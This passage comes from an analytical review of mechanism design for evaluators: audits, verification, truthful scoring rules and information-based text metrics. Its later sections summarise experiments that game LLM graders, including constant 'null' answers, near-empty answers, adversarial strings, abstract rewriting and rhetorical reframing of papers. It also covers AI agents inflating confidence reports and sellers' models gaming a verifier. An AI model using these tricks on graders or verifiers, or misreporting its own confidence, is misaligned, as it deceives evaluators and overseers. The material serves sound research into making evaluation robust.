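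This assumes that a submitter who is caught keeps the gain. If the submitter loses the gain too, the required fine falls only from 10 to 9.5. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies a similar condition to language models that submit proposals, and includes the effort of preparing each report. A smaller fine is enough to deter a misleading report that takes more effort than an honest one.

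Smaller fines still help when inflation is costly. In Frankel and Kartik's model, an expected fine of *rf* per point reduces inflation from *b*γ to (*b* − *rf*)γ, where *b* is the weight on the score and γ is gaming ability. In their simplest case, an expected fine of 0.25 lets the evaluator rely more on the score, raising the best weight from 0.59 to 0.68, and cuts the error from 0.29 to 0.19, before counting the cost of the audits.

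However, auditors are more likely to detect some tricks than others. An expert may easily spot an invented result but miss a tone that the AI grader overrates. Fines can't deter a trick that auditors never recognise, so submitters have a reason to switch to such tricks.

Detection without a penalty can be ineffective. Ederer and Min, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, model a sender whose lies the receiver sometimes detects. The sender lies more as detection improves, and if detection is weak enough, neither side's payoff changes. A funder that only flags suspicious proposals to its panel might get a similar result.

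### When submitters cannot pay large fines

Few evaluators can fine a submitter ten times what it gained. A journal can reject or retract a paper, and a funder can withhold a grant, but the submitter often has little else to lose.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a funder who has one grant to award and cannot fine applicants. Each applicant knows the value of its own project, which the funder can pay to check before awarding the grant. Under the best rule, the funder chooses a favoured applicant and a threshold. If no other applicant claims a value above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant without a check. Otherwise, the funder checks the highest claim and awards that applicant the grant if the claim is true.

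A funder has one grant to give to one of two applicants. Each project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and checking a claim costs 0.08. The funder should name one applicant the favourite in advance and give them the grant unchecked if the other applicant claims less than 0.4. Otherwise, the funder should check the higher claim. This rule yields an average of 0.61 after costs, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.50 for a lottery. When the applicants are alike beforehand, the funder can choose the favourite by lot and do just as well.

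Whether the funder can check claims before paying matters a great deal. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that the funder learns the truth only after paying and can then take back only part of the prize's value. If the highest claim wins, everyone makes the highest possible claim, and the prize is in effect awarded at random.

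To keep applicants honest, the funder has to give weak ones a reasonable chance of winning. If it can take back 30% of the prize, the weakest applicant must have at least 70% of the strongest one's chance, or the weakest would gain by lying. With many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of the rest, then picks a winner from the shortlist at random. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the winner's average value is only 0.54 when the funder can recover 30%, compared with 0.50 for a lottery. With 90% recovery, the average rises to 0.76.

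Grades are different because there is no single prize. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies students who report their own scores on a home exam and can lie without effort. The teacher can retest some of them, but must make honesty the best strategy for every student and never punish an honest one. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let −ξ be the lowest grade the teacher can give.

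The best rule gives everyone at least a minimum grade of γ without a check. The teacher checks a higher claim of *t* with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ)

and gives −ξ to anyone who lied. A liar's average grade is then exactly γ, whatever the claim, so lying never beats accepting the minimum. The table shows how often the teacher has to check a claim of 0.8.

| Minimum grade γ | No grades below 0 (ξ = 0) | Grades down to −1 (ξ = 1) | Grades down to −9 (ξ = 9) |
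|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 11% | 2% |

If grades can't go below zero and some students would score zero, a teacher who wants every grade to be accurate has to check everyone. A teacher who accepts slightly inflated grades for the weakest students can make many fewer checks. For the distribution of American SAT scores, Meir and colleagues find that checking 20% of students keeps the average overstatement below 5% of the grade.

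The problem is harder when checks are noisy, as expert judgements of papers and proposals usually are. An honest student can have a bad day in the retest, so the teacher can no longer treat every shortfall as a lie. Meir and colleagues then turn to proper scoring rules, the forecasting payments described earlier. In their simplest version, the teacher checks a claim of *t* with probability *t*. An unchecked student gets *t* + ¼, and a checked student who scores *s* in the retest gets 2*s* − ¾. If the student's expected retest score is *m*, the average grade is

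¼ + 2tm − t²

which is highest at *t* = *m*. Honesty is therefore optimal regardless of the noise. But if competence is evenly spread, the teacher has to check half the students, some grades can fall as low as −¾, and the average grade is still about 0.08 too high.

Both rules call for checking high claims more often. An evaluator with an AI grader could similarly have experts focus on the submissions with the highest scores, where undetected inflation does the most damage.

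A funder could also match the check to the claim, for example by asking one applicant for the raw data behind a pilot study and another for a demonstration of working software. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) study tests that different types of submitters pass with different probabilities, and ask when each type has one test that best screens out all other types.

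### The case for publishing the rule

Secrecy has drawbacks that most of these models leave out. A rejected applicant can't contest a rule she has never seen, or check whether the evaluator applied it to everyone. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can make evaluations harder to audit and less accountable to the public. A hidden rule also gives submitters less guidance. A student who doesn't know that the teacher cares more about evidence than style may spend a week improving the wrong thing, much as suppliers in Asker and Cantillon's beauty contest sometimes offer the wrong quality.

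Hidden rules also tend to leak unevenly. Former panel members, repeat applicants and universities with large grant offices learn what a funder rewards. Inflation then varies between applicants, so a hidden rule that half of them have worked out may do more harm than a published one.

The main reply to the case for publishing a rule is that publication doesn't make the rule fair if only some submitters have the resources to optimise against it, and that advice on raising a score doesn't always help people do better work. Ederer and colleagues cite the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, which published its weights. Schools cut full-time places to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

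An evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the procedure and hiding only the test itself. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret until after the exam. Blum and Hardt's rule is public, and only the labels are hidden. In Ederer and colleagues' model, submitters know both possible weightings and the odds of each. An audit policy must be public, because its fines deter only submitters who know about them.

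The evaluator can prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the submissions by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test in advance. This is a short code that anyone can later check against the released test. Submitters still learn from the released test what the evaluator looks for, so the evaluator needs a supply of new tasks.

This compromise suits AI benchmarks better than grants or grades. A company that does badly on a private benchmark can usually manage without a detailed explanation, but a rejected applicant or a student with a poor grade has a stronger claim to one. An evaluator that explains every rejection will gradually reveal its rule, even if it never publishes it.

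## Scoring a text by the information it shares with a reference

An evaluator of written work can publish its scoring rule and hide only a reference, much as Blum and Hardt's leaderboard hides its labels. The reference is something the submitter didn't write, such as an expert's answer, a source document or other people's reports. The evaluator scores a text by what it reveals about the reference, rather than by asking an AI grader how good the text is. The submitters in this section are mostly reviewers, because several people often report on the same work.

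### Paying for an honest probability

The idea comes from proper scoring rules, introduced earlier as a way to set payments for forecasts. Suppose a student reviews a classmate's proof and reports a probability that it is correct. The instructor then checks the proof and scores the report with the quadratic rule from the rain example. Any dishonest report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the student's true belief. If the student believes the probability is 0.8, an honest report earns 0.84 on average, a report of 1 earns 0.80, and a report of 0.5 earns 0.75.

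The payment also rewards knowledge. If 60% of proofs are correct, a student who hasn't read this one does best by reporting 0.6, which earns 0.76 on average. A student who reads it and works out the right answer earns 1.

### From probabilities to written reviews

Students learn more from writing comments than from filling in probabilities, so *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses a language model to turn comments into reports that a proper scoring rule can evaluate. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and builds on it.

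The model first extracts a list of points, such as "the base case is missing", from the instructor's reviews of every submission for one assignment. For each point, it then classifies a review as agreeing, disagreeing or not mentioning it. The share of instructor reviews that agree becomes the prior for that point, and a student who doesn't mention the point is treated as reporting the prior. A proper scoring rule compares the student's review with the instructor's on each point, and the student's score is the average.

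Suppose the base case is missing from 20% of submissions. One of the rules that Wu and Hartline tested gives these scores:

| Student's review | Base case missing (20%) | Base case present (80%) | Average for a student who hasn't read the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is missing | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is present | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

A student who guesses scores no higher than one who stays silent, while a student who reads the proof and gets the point right earns 0.7 on average. An ordinary AI grader doesn't guarantee this, and Lu and colleagues warn that invented comments can raise the score it gives.

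The guarantee holds only if the model interprets the instructor's reviews correctly and misreads a student's position on each point less than half the time. If it misread positions more often than that, a student would do better to write the opposite of what she believed. A bad list of points wouldn't give students a reason to be dishonest, but it would reward them for discussing things that don't matter.

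A student who knows nothing about the proof can't expect to score higher than she would by staying silent, even if the model misreads reviews badly, because any opinion it attributes to her is unrelated to the truth. This is the main advantage over asking the model for a quality score. A student who learns to manipulate the model can only change which opinion it attributes to her, and she already wants it to attribute the right one.

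The prior also has to be right. If the base case is missing from 30% of submissions but the instructor's reviews suggest 20%, a student who always says it is missing earns 0.56 without reading anything. Lu and colleagues had only six to eight submissions per assignment, so errors of that size are likely.

A truthful rule can still give weight to different comments than the instructor would. Lu and colleagues therefore search among truthful rules for the one whose scores come closest to the instructor's. They used 516 student reviews from two algorithms courses. The fitted rule had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's scores, compared with 0.29 for the best unfitted version of *ElicitationGPT* and 0.55 for a Gemini 2.5 model that graded the reviews directly.

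The 0.72 is probably too high, because the rule has six adjustable values for every point, there were only about 23 reviews per assignment, and the main analysis describes no separate test data. The comparison with the unfitted rule still shows that a truthful rule can have very badly chosen weights.

### Mutual information

Many evaluators have no instructor's answer, only several reports of uncertain quality. They can still measure how much one report tells them about another. If X is the submission and Y the reference, their *mutual information* is

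I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of possible texts. It compares how often two texts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, and it is zero when they are unrelated. The *total-variation* version measures the same gap without a logarithm:

½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

Suppose a reviewer and a reference each call half of all papers sound and half flawed, and they agree 80% of the time. The table gives the total-variation version of their shared information for different ways of reporting.

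| What the reviewer reports | Agreement with the reference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Her honest verdict | 80% | 0.30 |
| A coin flip for a quarter of the papers | 72.5% | 0.225 |
| "Sound" for every paper | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of her verdict | 20% | 0.30 |

Simple agreement would be a poor substitute for shared information. If 90% of the reference verdicts were "sound", a reviewer who always wrote "sound" would agree with them 90% of the time but share no information with them.

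Processing a text without adding knowledge can't raise its mutual information with the reference. This is the *data-processing inequality*. A reader could do the same rewriting themselves, so they can't infer more about the reference from a rewritten review than from the original. The inequality covers every kind of polishing, including tricks nobody has thought of yet, as long as the submitter can't see the reference while rewriting.

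The last row of the table shows that a reviewer who reverses every verdict scores as well as if she had been honest, because anyone who knows her habit can undo it. Under mutual information, lying therefore never scores higher than honesty, but it can score the same.

### Why the estimate can still be gamed

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible reviews, so evaluators have to estimate mutual information with a language model. Xu and colleagues compare several ways to do this. GEM measures how much better a language model predicts the reference after reading the submission. Another method asks a model whether the submission and a reference describe the same item, once with the matching reference and once with a reference from an unrelated task, and takes the difference.

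Xu and colleagues add a version that splits each reference into separate statements and checks which of them the submission supports. If a review supports six of the ten statements in its own reference and one of the ten in an unrelated reference, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Adding stock complaints that match two more statements in each reference leaves the score at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information but not to these estimates. Xu and colleagues show that if the average estimate is within ε of the truth for every possible rewriting, no rewriting can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. With an ε of 0.1, a review that scores 0.5 could gain up to 0.2. The condition is also hard to meet, because it has to hold for strange texts the model has never seen, and a submitter who experiments with the metric is looking for those texts.

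Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, give a reason to prefer the total-variation version. An evaluator that assumes nothing about how submitters write can reliably certify only a limited amount of shared information from *N* pairs of texts. For the logarithmic version, the limit is log(2*kN*²), where 1/*k* is an allowance for failure, so certifying ten more bits takes at least 32 times as many pairs. For the total-variation version, which can't exceed 1, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*kN*²), which is very close to 1 even for small samples. But these are upper limits on what any method could certify, so they don't show that a particular language model estimates either version well.

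### Comparing the metrics with AI graders

Xu and colleagues tested the metrics on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, four of which included human ratings. To test whether the metrics detected lost information, they deleted every other sentence, compressed texts to about a tenth of their length, reversed verdicts or had a model write a new text from very little context. To test resistance to manipulation, they rephrased texts, added filler or changed the tone. A metric failed a degradation test if its average score didn't fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly.

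| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI graders (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Same item or not, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Supported statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests when used as an ordinary grader and none when asked to check which statements a text supported. The change in the question therefore explains the improvement better than the choice of model does.

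A noisy metric can pass the manipulation tests only because none of its score changes are statistically significant. This probably helped the whole-text method, which also missed 15 of the 37 degradations. In one set of student reviews, the whole-text method's estimated response to rephrasing had a margin of error of 0.16 standard deviations. The statement method's margin was 0.07, slightly smaller than the margins for three of the AI graders, and its estimated change was zero. The statement method's lack of failures is therefore better evidence that it resists manipulation, at least by the fixed rewrites in the test.

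The statement method's drawback is weaker agreement with people. On news summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for the best AI grader. People value clarity and organisation as well as information, and a metric that ignores rephrasing can't reward a clearer text.

One degradation test is hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new answers to medical questions from the question alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations above the originals. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, but a capable model knows a good deal of medicine, so some of the new answers may really have been better.

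### When fabricated summaries win

Robertson and Koyejo ran a larger comparison across ten tasks, covering translation, summarization and peer review. For each task, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to respond in about 30 ways, some faithful to the source and others deceptive or lazy. The same model then evaluated the responses, either by choosing the better of two or by judging whether two came from the same source.

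The same-source question separated good-faith from problematic responses by more than half a standard deviation in all ten tasks. When the grader couldn't see the source, the quality question did so in only four tasks, and in three tasks the grader preferred the problematic responses overall. When the grader could see the source, the quality question succeeded in nine tasks and beat the same-source question in two of them, so an evaluator that can supply the source has less to gain from switching to the same-source question.

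The table shows some of the individual results. The AI grader's scores are average win rates against other responses.

| Text | AI grader without source | AI grader with source | Same-source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News summaries** | | | |
| Written by people | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Faithful, by AI | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Invented conspiracy, by AI | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| **Reviews of scientific papers** | | | |
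| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Faithful, by AI | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Misdescribes the paper's methods, by AI | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Low effort, by AI | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

The AI grader ranked summaries containing an invented conspiracy far above the human-written ones, even when it had access to the article. Part of the gap may be due to a preference for fuller texts, since the grader's instructions mentioned depth and level of detail. Even so, the ranking would still be a problem for an evaluator who wants accurate summaries.

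The same-source method hardly solves this problem. It scored the human summaries at 0.64 and the conspiracies at 0.62, presumably because a conspiracy theory about an article still mentions the people and events in it. It also scored low-effort AI reviews higher than the human ones. Peer review was its weakest task overall, where it correctly ranked pairs of faithful reviews against pairs with one problematic review 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

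Robertson and Koyejo also made surface changes to summaries of Reddit posts, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting short codes. The same-source method's accuracy fell from 77% to 71% at worst, while the accuracy of the grader with access to the source fell from 66% to 54%. But all four changes raised the average same-source score, three of them significantly, because two texts that share an odd pattern look more closely related.

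### Peers who agree on the wrong thing

*Peer prediction* methods use other people's reports as the reference. They need peers who know something about the work, and they are vulnerable to peers who coordinate. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example agree to call a paper sound whenever its title starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If that rule splits the papers evenly, the mutual information between their reports is 0.50 without anyone reading a paper, compared with 0.30 when they read the papers and report honestly.

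The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it implies only that one reviewer can't gain by reworking her own report while the other reports stay the same, not that honest reporting scores higher than a scheme everybody joins. Reviewers who all paste papers into the same chatbot might share its habits in much the same way without any agreement. A reference from an expert outside the group would remove most of the reward for such schemes, and the evaluator could use one for a random sample of papers.

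A submitter can also pad a report with details from the source so that it overlaps with whatever other people happen to mention. Robertson and Koyejo say their guarantees don't cover this strategy and that they did not test it.

Scoring by shared information fails to reward original findings, even when everyone is honest. If one reviewer finds a fatal error that the others missed, it adds nothing to her score because no statement in the reference matches it. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their method measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

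A proposal for new research has no reference in this sense, and a funder is unlikely to want to reward proposals for resembling one another. CRANE could have used these methods to check its AI tool's assessments against those of human reviewers, but not to choose the best project.

### When the reporter also wants a particular decision

So far, the submitter has cared only about the score, but applicants usually care more about what the score leads to. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that reports its chance of success, receives a proper score for accuracy and also benefits if the evaluator approves its plan. One of their examples is an AI system that states its confidence before acting without human review.

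Let *b* be the agent's true chance of success and *r* its report. With the quadratic score, exaggerating lowers the agent's expected score by (*r* − *b*)². Suppose approval is worth 0.09 in the same units, and the evaluator wants to approve only agents with a chance of at least 0.4. If it approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent with a true chance of 0.2 will claim 0.4, because it loses only 0.04 by exaggerating and gains 0.09 from approval. The evaluator will therefore approve every agent whose true chance is above 0.1.

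Lovén and Tarkoma prove that an evaluator with only an approval rule can't avoid this conflict. An approval rule keeps every report honest only if it ignores the report, and then it can't separate good plans from bad ones. They credit the core of this impossibility result to earlier work by Boutilier, and add that the evaluator's best rule itself creates the incentive to misreport.

Their solution is to expect the exaggeration and raise the cutoff to 0.7. An agent with a true chance of 0.4 would have to exaggerate by 0.3, which incurs a penalty of exactly 0.09, so agents below 0.4 don't try to reach the cutoff. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and receive approval. The evaluator makes the right decision every time even though many reports are false, much as in Perez-Richet and Skreta's test with a raised pass mark. The same cutoff works for any distribution of agents.

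The cutoff doesn't have to be sharp, but the chance of approval has to rise steeply. If it rises in a straight line up to 0.7, the line must start no lower than 0.55. With a gentler slope, agents just above 0.4 don't find it worthwhile to go all the way to 0.7, so they are approved only some of the time. The loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so a slope that is slightly too gentle does almost no harm.

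If approval is worth more than 0.36 in this example, some bad agents gain from it even when they must claim certainty to get it. The evaluator then has to make approval uncertain. If approval is worth 0.72, the evaluator can approve claims of certainty half the time and reject everything else, which keeps the bad agents out but also turns away half of the good ones.

The evaluator must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If that value is 0.16 rather than 0.09, a cutoff of 0.7 lets in everyone above 0.3. If it is 0.04, agents between 0.4 and 0.5 miss out on approval. When some submitters value approval more than others, no single cutoff is right for all of them. This is the familiar problem that inflating a report hurts some submitters more than others. The model also needs an outcome for every report, but rejected projects never have one.

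False reports do more damage when someone else relies on them. In a hospital, a doctor might read a triage score that the system inflated to get past an approval rule. Every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 sends the same report, so the doctor can't recover the true chance from it. An evaluator that can charge for approval can restore honest reports by setting a fee equal to what approval is worth to the agent, though this doesn't improve the approval decisions.

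### A market that pays sellers on a verifier's signal

The desire for sales can distort reports in the same way as the desire for approval. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marketplace for language models that sellers have already trained to write in a particular style. The closer a model is to the style a buyer wants, the less further training it needs. Sellers describe their model's style as a list of numbers, and they are tempted to claim whatever style is popular.

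The platform runs each model on hidden prompts and measures the style of its output. It then adjusts the seller's payment for each sale with a quadratic proper scoring rule. In the default design, a claim at distance *d* from the true style costs the seller an average of 0.6*d*² times the price, ignoring a floor that protects honest sellers from unlucky measurements.

This makes honesty optimal for each sale but not necessarily for total profit, because a false claim can attract more buyers. Suppose an honest seller makes ten sales and keeps half the price of each. A false claim at a distance of 0.5 costs the seller 15% of the price per sale. If the claim raises sales to 12, the seller gains the price of one item from the extra sales but loses 1.8 times that price through the score, so honesty is more profitable. If it raises sales to 16, the gain is 3 times the price and the loss is 2.4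 times, so the false claim is more profitable. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is the seller's best response exactly when no false claim brings in more from extra sales than it loses through the score.

In their simulation with 50 sellers and 500 buyers, the average error in style claims fell from 0.424 to 0.015. Buyers and sellers together obtained 96.3% of the benefit possible with perfect information, compared with 85.5% when buyers had to trust the sellers' claims.

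The practical gain was smaller. Shen and colleagues also trained real models for three tasks, including medical questions and business email. Buyers who used the marketplace's signal needed 366 training steps on average, 8.5% fewer than the 400 needed by buyers who relied on the claims (95% confidence interval: 1.0% to 15.9%).

The guarantee assumes that sellers neither target the verifier nor coordinate. In further simulations, some sellers trained their models to show a popular style on the verifier's prompts without becoming more useful to buyers. When these sellers completely controlled the verifier's signal, the market obtained only 68.9% of the possible benefit, barely more than the 66.5% it obtained with no verifier when dishonest sellers' claims exactly matched what buyers wanted.

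## Experiments that rewrite submissions for a fixed AI grader

Most AI graders judge a submission's text directly, with no hidden reference to compare it with. To find out how much a submitter can gain from such a grader, researchers rewrite a submission without changing its content, keep the grader fixed, and measure any rise in the score.

### Constant answers and empty strings

An early demonstration, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI grader compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the null model had a win rate of 86.5%. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, it got 9.55. The benchmarks' designers had already introduced corrections for length and style, but these target patterns found in ordinary answers.

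*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders sometimes marked nearly empty answers as correct. GPT-4o accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on graders, this happens because graders tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the submitted answer, and larger models do this more.

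*One Token* then trained its own graders to resist such answers, and their error rate fell to almost zero. Other graders stayed vulnerable. In tests with six open-weight models, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found new strings that pushed the false acceptance rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset.

An evaluator can catch these tricks without a better grader by checking that an answer isn't empty and that different questions get different answers, but a well-written paper has no such obvious sign of a trick.

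### Rephrasing only the abstract

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of each paper's text. The main test used 80 rejected papers. Half were written by humans and submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and half came from a conference for AI-generated research.

In each round, a language model usually wrote four new versions of the abstract. An AI grader reviewed the paper six times with each version, and the version with the highest average rating replaced the current abstract if it scored higher. After five rounds, the researchers compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the final one.

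The rewriting model rephrased submissions in three ways. In the first, it had to preserve the meaning exactly, and it discarded versions that it judged not equivalent. In the second, it wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, with instructions to add no unsupported claims. In the third, it exaggerated the paper's contributions.

With the best of the three for each paper, the rating rose significantly for about 38% of papers. Among those papers, the average gain on a 10-point scale was 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Optimizing one abstract took about five minutes and cost $1.

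The 38% is well above what chance would produce. A useless rephrasing would pass the significance test about 5% of the time, so at least one of three would pass at most about 15% of the time. The paper also reports that the average rating rose, significantly or not, for more than 60% of papers, but this is weak evidence. If rephrasing had no effect, the original and the three new versions would be equally likely to get the highest average, and the best of the three would beat the original up to 75% of the time.

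The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 exclude the papers where the attack failed. If those papers gained nothing, the average gains over all papers were roughly 0.5 and 0.3.

Only the abstracts changed, so the experiments and results stayed the same. The 38% includes exaggerated abstracts, though, so it isn't the success rate for rewording that strictly preserves meaning. The second method, writing from a summary, worked best. Its abstracts were slightly less predictable to a small language model than the originals, so smoother prose probably doesn't explain the gain. The graders also raised scores for soundness and contribution more than scores for presentation, the only one of the three that an abstract could plausibly improve.

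The attack was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract made up only 1.5% of the text. Writing from a summary succeeded on four of them with Gemini, with an average gain of 0.66, and on one with GPT, the number expected by chance.

### Ten rounds of editing without selection

*Review Arcade* edited whole papers instead. It used 984 submissions to a review system shared by computational linguistics conferences, about a third of them rejected. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. In the constrained version, the instructions allowed only superficial edits. The final score was higher than the first for 36% of papers, the same for 42% and lower for 22%.

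The grader was noisy enough to produce much of this movement by itself. When the researchers had it rescore unedited papers, 27% of the scores went up and 28% went down. With editing, increases exceeded decreases by 14 percentage points. The average effect of editing was statistically clear but small, at 0.20 standard deviations.

The 36% here and the 38% in the abstract experiment measure different things. *Review Arcade* counted any increase between two single scores, while the other study required a significant difference between two sets of eight scores. Selection is the bigger reason the effect sizes differ. The abstract experiment discarded every version that didn't raise the average rating. *Review Arcade* applied each edit that passed a check on its type, regardless of its effect on the score, so edits that lowered the score accumulated along with those that raised it. Its sample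 also consisted mostly of accepted papers, which gained less.

When the editor could fabricate evidence, scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 28%, a weaker effect than with superficial edits. The editor mostly added methodological details and rarely invented results, and its additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper.

The researchers could not decide whether the superficial edits had gamed the grader or improved the papers. Many edits clarified the text without changing the research. Others reorganised the text, which may have improved the papers. Human reviews of both versions could test this, but reviewers had seen only the originals, and the researchers considered it virtually impossible to collect comparable reviews afterwards.

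### Inflation or improvement?

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase its methods section, but could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. The system revised recent unpublished papers for up to eight rounds, using the grader's comments to choose each revision and keeping only the versions that did better. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average across three graders, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point.

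These are the largest gains in any of the experiments, but the content changed more than the limits suggest. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged the content preserved in only 20. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, while the main claims scored 0.97. Yang and colleagues treat the claims as part of the presentation, which seems too generous because a reviewer's job includes checking whether the evidence supports the claims.

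Their example of a successful revision is more persuasive. The grader had criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised version called the same datasets "complementary data regimes", and the grader then listed this as a strength. The paper's rating rose from 3 to 6 without any new evidence. Reframing like this usually worked better than polishing. Versions that repositioned the paper among related work were kept 49% of the time, compared with 28% for versions with local polishing.

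Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked for a single rewrite. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and grader, the grader's score rose by an average of 0.45 points. In response to the objection that rewriting simply makes papers better, they accept that AI can improve readability but point out that nobody checked these rewrites and that the more substantive edits were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

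*Review Arcade* used similar instructions but left out those that might encourage substantive changes, and it found no significant gain. So substantive changes may account for part of the 0.45, though the two studies also used different graders.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that scores can rise while the text gets worse. In the study, language models revised paragraphs from older computer science papers, either by polishing them or by addressing concerns a reviewer might raise. When asked to address concerns, the models added qualifications, such as a warning that a comparison does not by itself establish an explanation. Two AI graders rated these versions 0.69 to 1.29 points higher than the polished ones, depending on which model wrote them.

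When the researchers then deleted only the qualifications, ratings fell by an average of 0.82 points. Two annotators with access to the full papers had examined 60 such qualifications, and both judged 36 of them redundant. Four doctoral students also rated paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that added the most qualifications, for ease of reading. They gave the versions written for reviewers 5.05 out of 7 and the polished versions 5.75.

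Some of the revision improved the papers. GPT-6 Astra withdrew some of the authors' claims, and the annotators mostly found that those claims had gone beyond the evidence. Deleting the qualifications also shortened the text, and ratings fell further when more words were cut, so part of the 0.82 may be a penalty for lost content. The sample of four readers is also very small. Still, an evaluator who wants readable papers would be rewarding the wrong thing by relying on these ratings.

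### What inflation costs

Baumann and colleagues paid about 25 cents per paper for their average gain of 0.45 points. Spending $1 to optimize an abstract gained about the same. These prices are trivial next to the value of a publication or a grant, so the expense will deter almost nobody. The remaining deterrents are mostly scruples, fear of exposure, and not knowing that the method works.

Larger budgets do produce larger gains. In the experiment on abstracts, the researchers used about 17 times the ordinary budget on one paper where that budget had failed to produce a significant gain. The total gain rose from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. Under the quadratic inflation cost used earlier, 17 times the budget would produce about four times the inflation, but here it produced three times. This suggests that the cost rises at least as steeply as the models assumed, though one paper can't establish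 a cost curve.

Some limits also seem hard to overcome by spending more. Yang and colleagues got most of their gains in the first few rounds, and papers with real gaps in their experiments stalled at ratings of about 5.0 to 5.5.

This matters for the theory, because Frankel and Kartik's case for committing to a low weight depends on submitters inflating less when the score counts for less. A submitter who can reach the limit for a few dollars will go there at almost any weight. If the amount of inflation is fixed, with variance σ² relative to that of quality, the evaluator's error becomes

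(1 − b)² + b²σ²

and the best weight is *b* = 1/(1 + σ²). That is also the weight the evaluator would get by re-estimating the relationship from new submissions. Commitment then has no extra value, except against submitters whose scruples give way only when enough is at stake.

Submitters rarely know exactly which grader they will face, but they still have good reason to practise on a substitute. When Yang and colleagues tested revised papers on a different grader from the one used to revise them, the average gain was 0.88 points, about 60% of the 1.42-point gain on the original grader.

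### Who gains

These experiments consistently found that rewriting raised some submissions' scores more than others, which can change the ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. They rewrote 120 ICLR papers into 4,080 versions, changing six aspects of the writing in opposite directions. For example, one version emphasised the reported comparisons and another played them down. Five AI graders then scored everything.

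Emphasising the evidence raised ratings by 0.29 points on average, and playing it down lowered them by 0.30. More cautious claims of novelty lowered them by 0.35 points. Simpler or more sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

The score gain depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. When the researchers combined all six favourable changes, Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. Two authors who follow the same advice could therefore get quite different results if they subscribe to different models.

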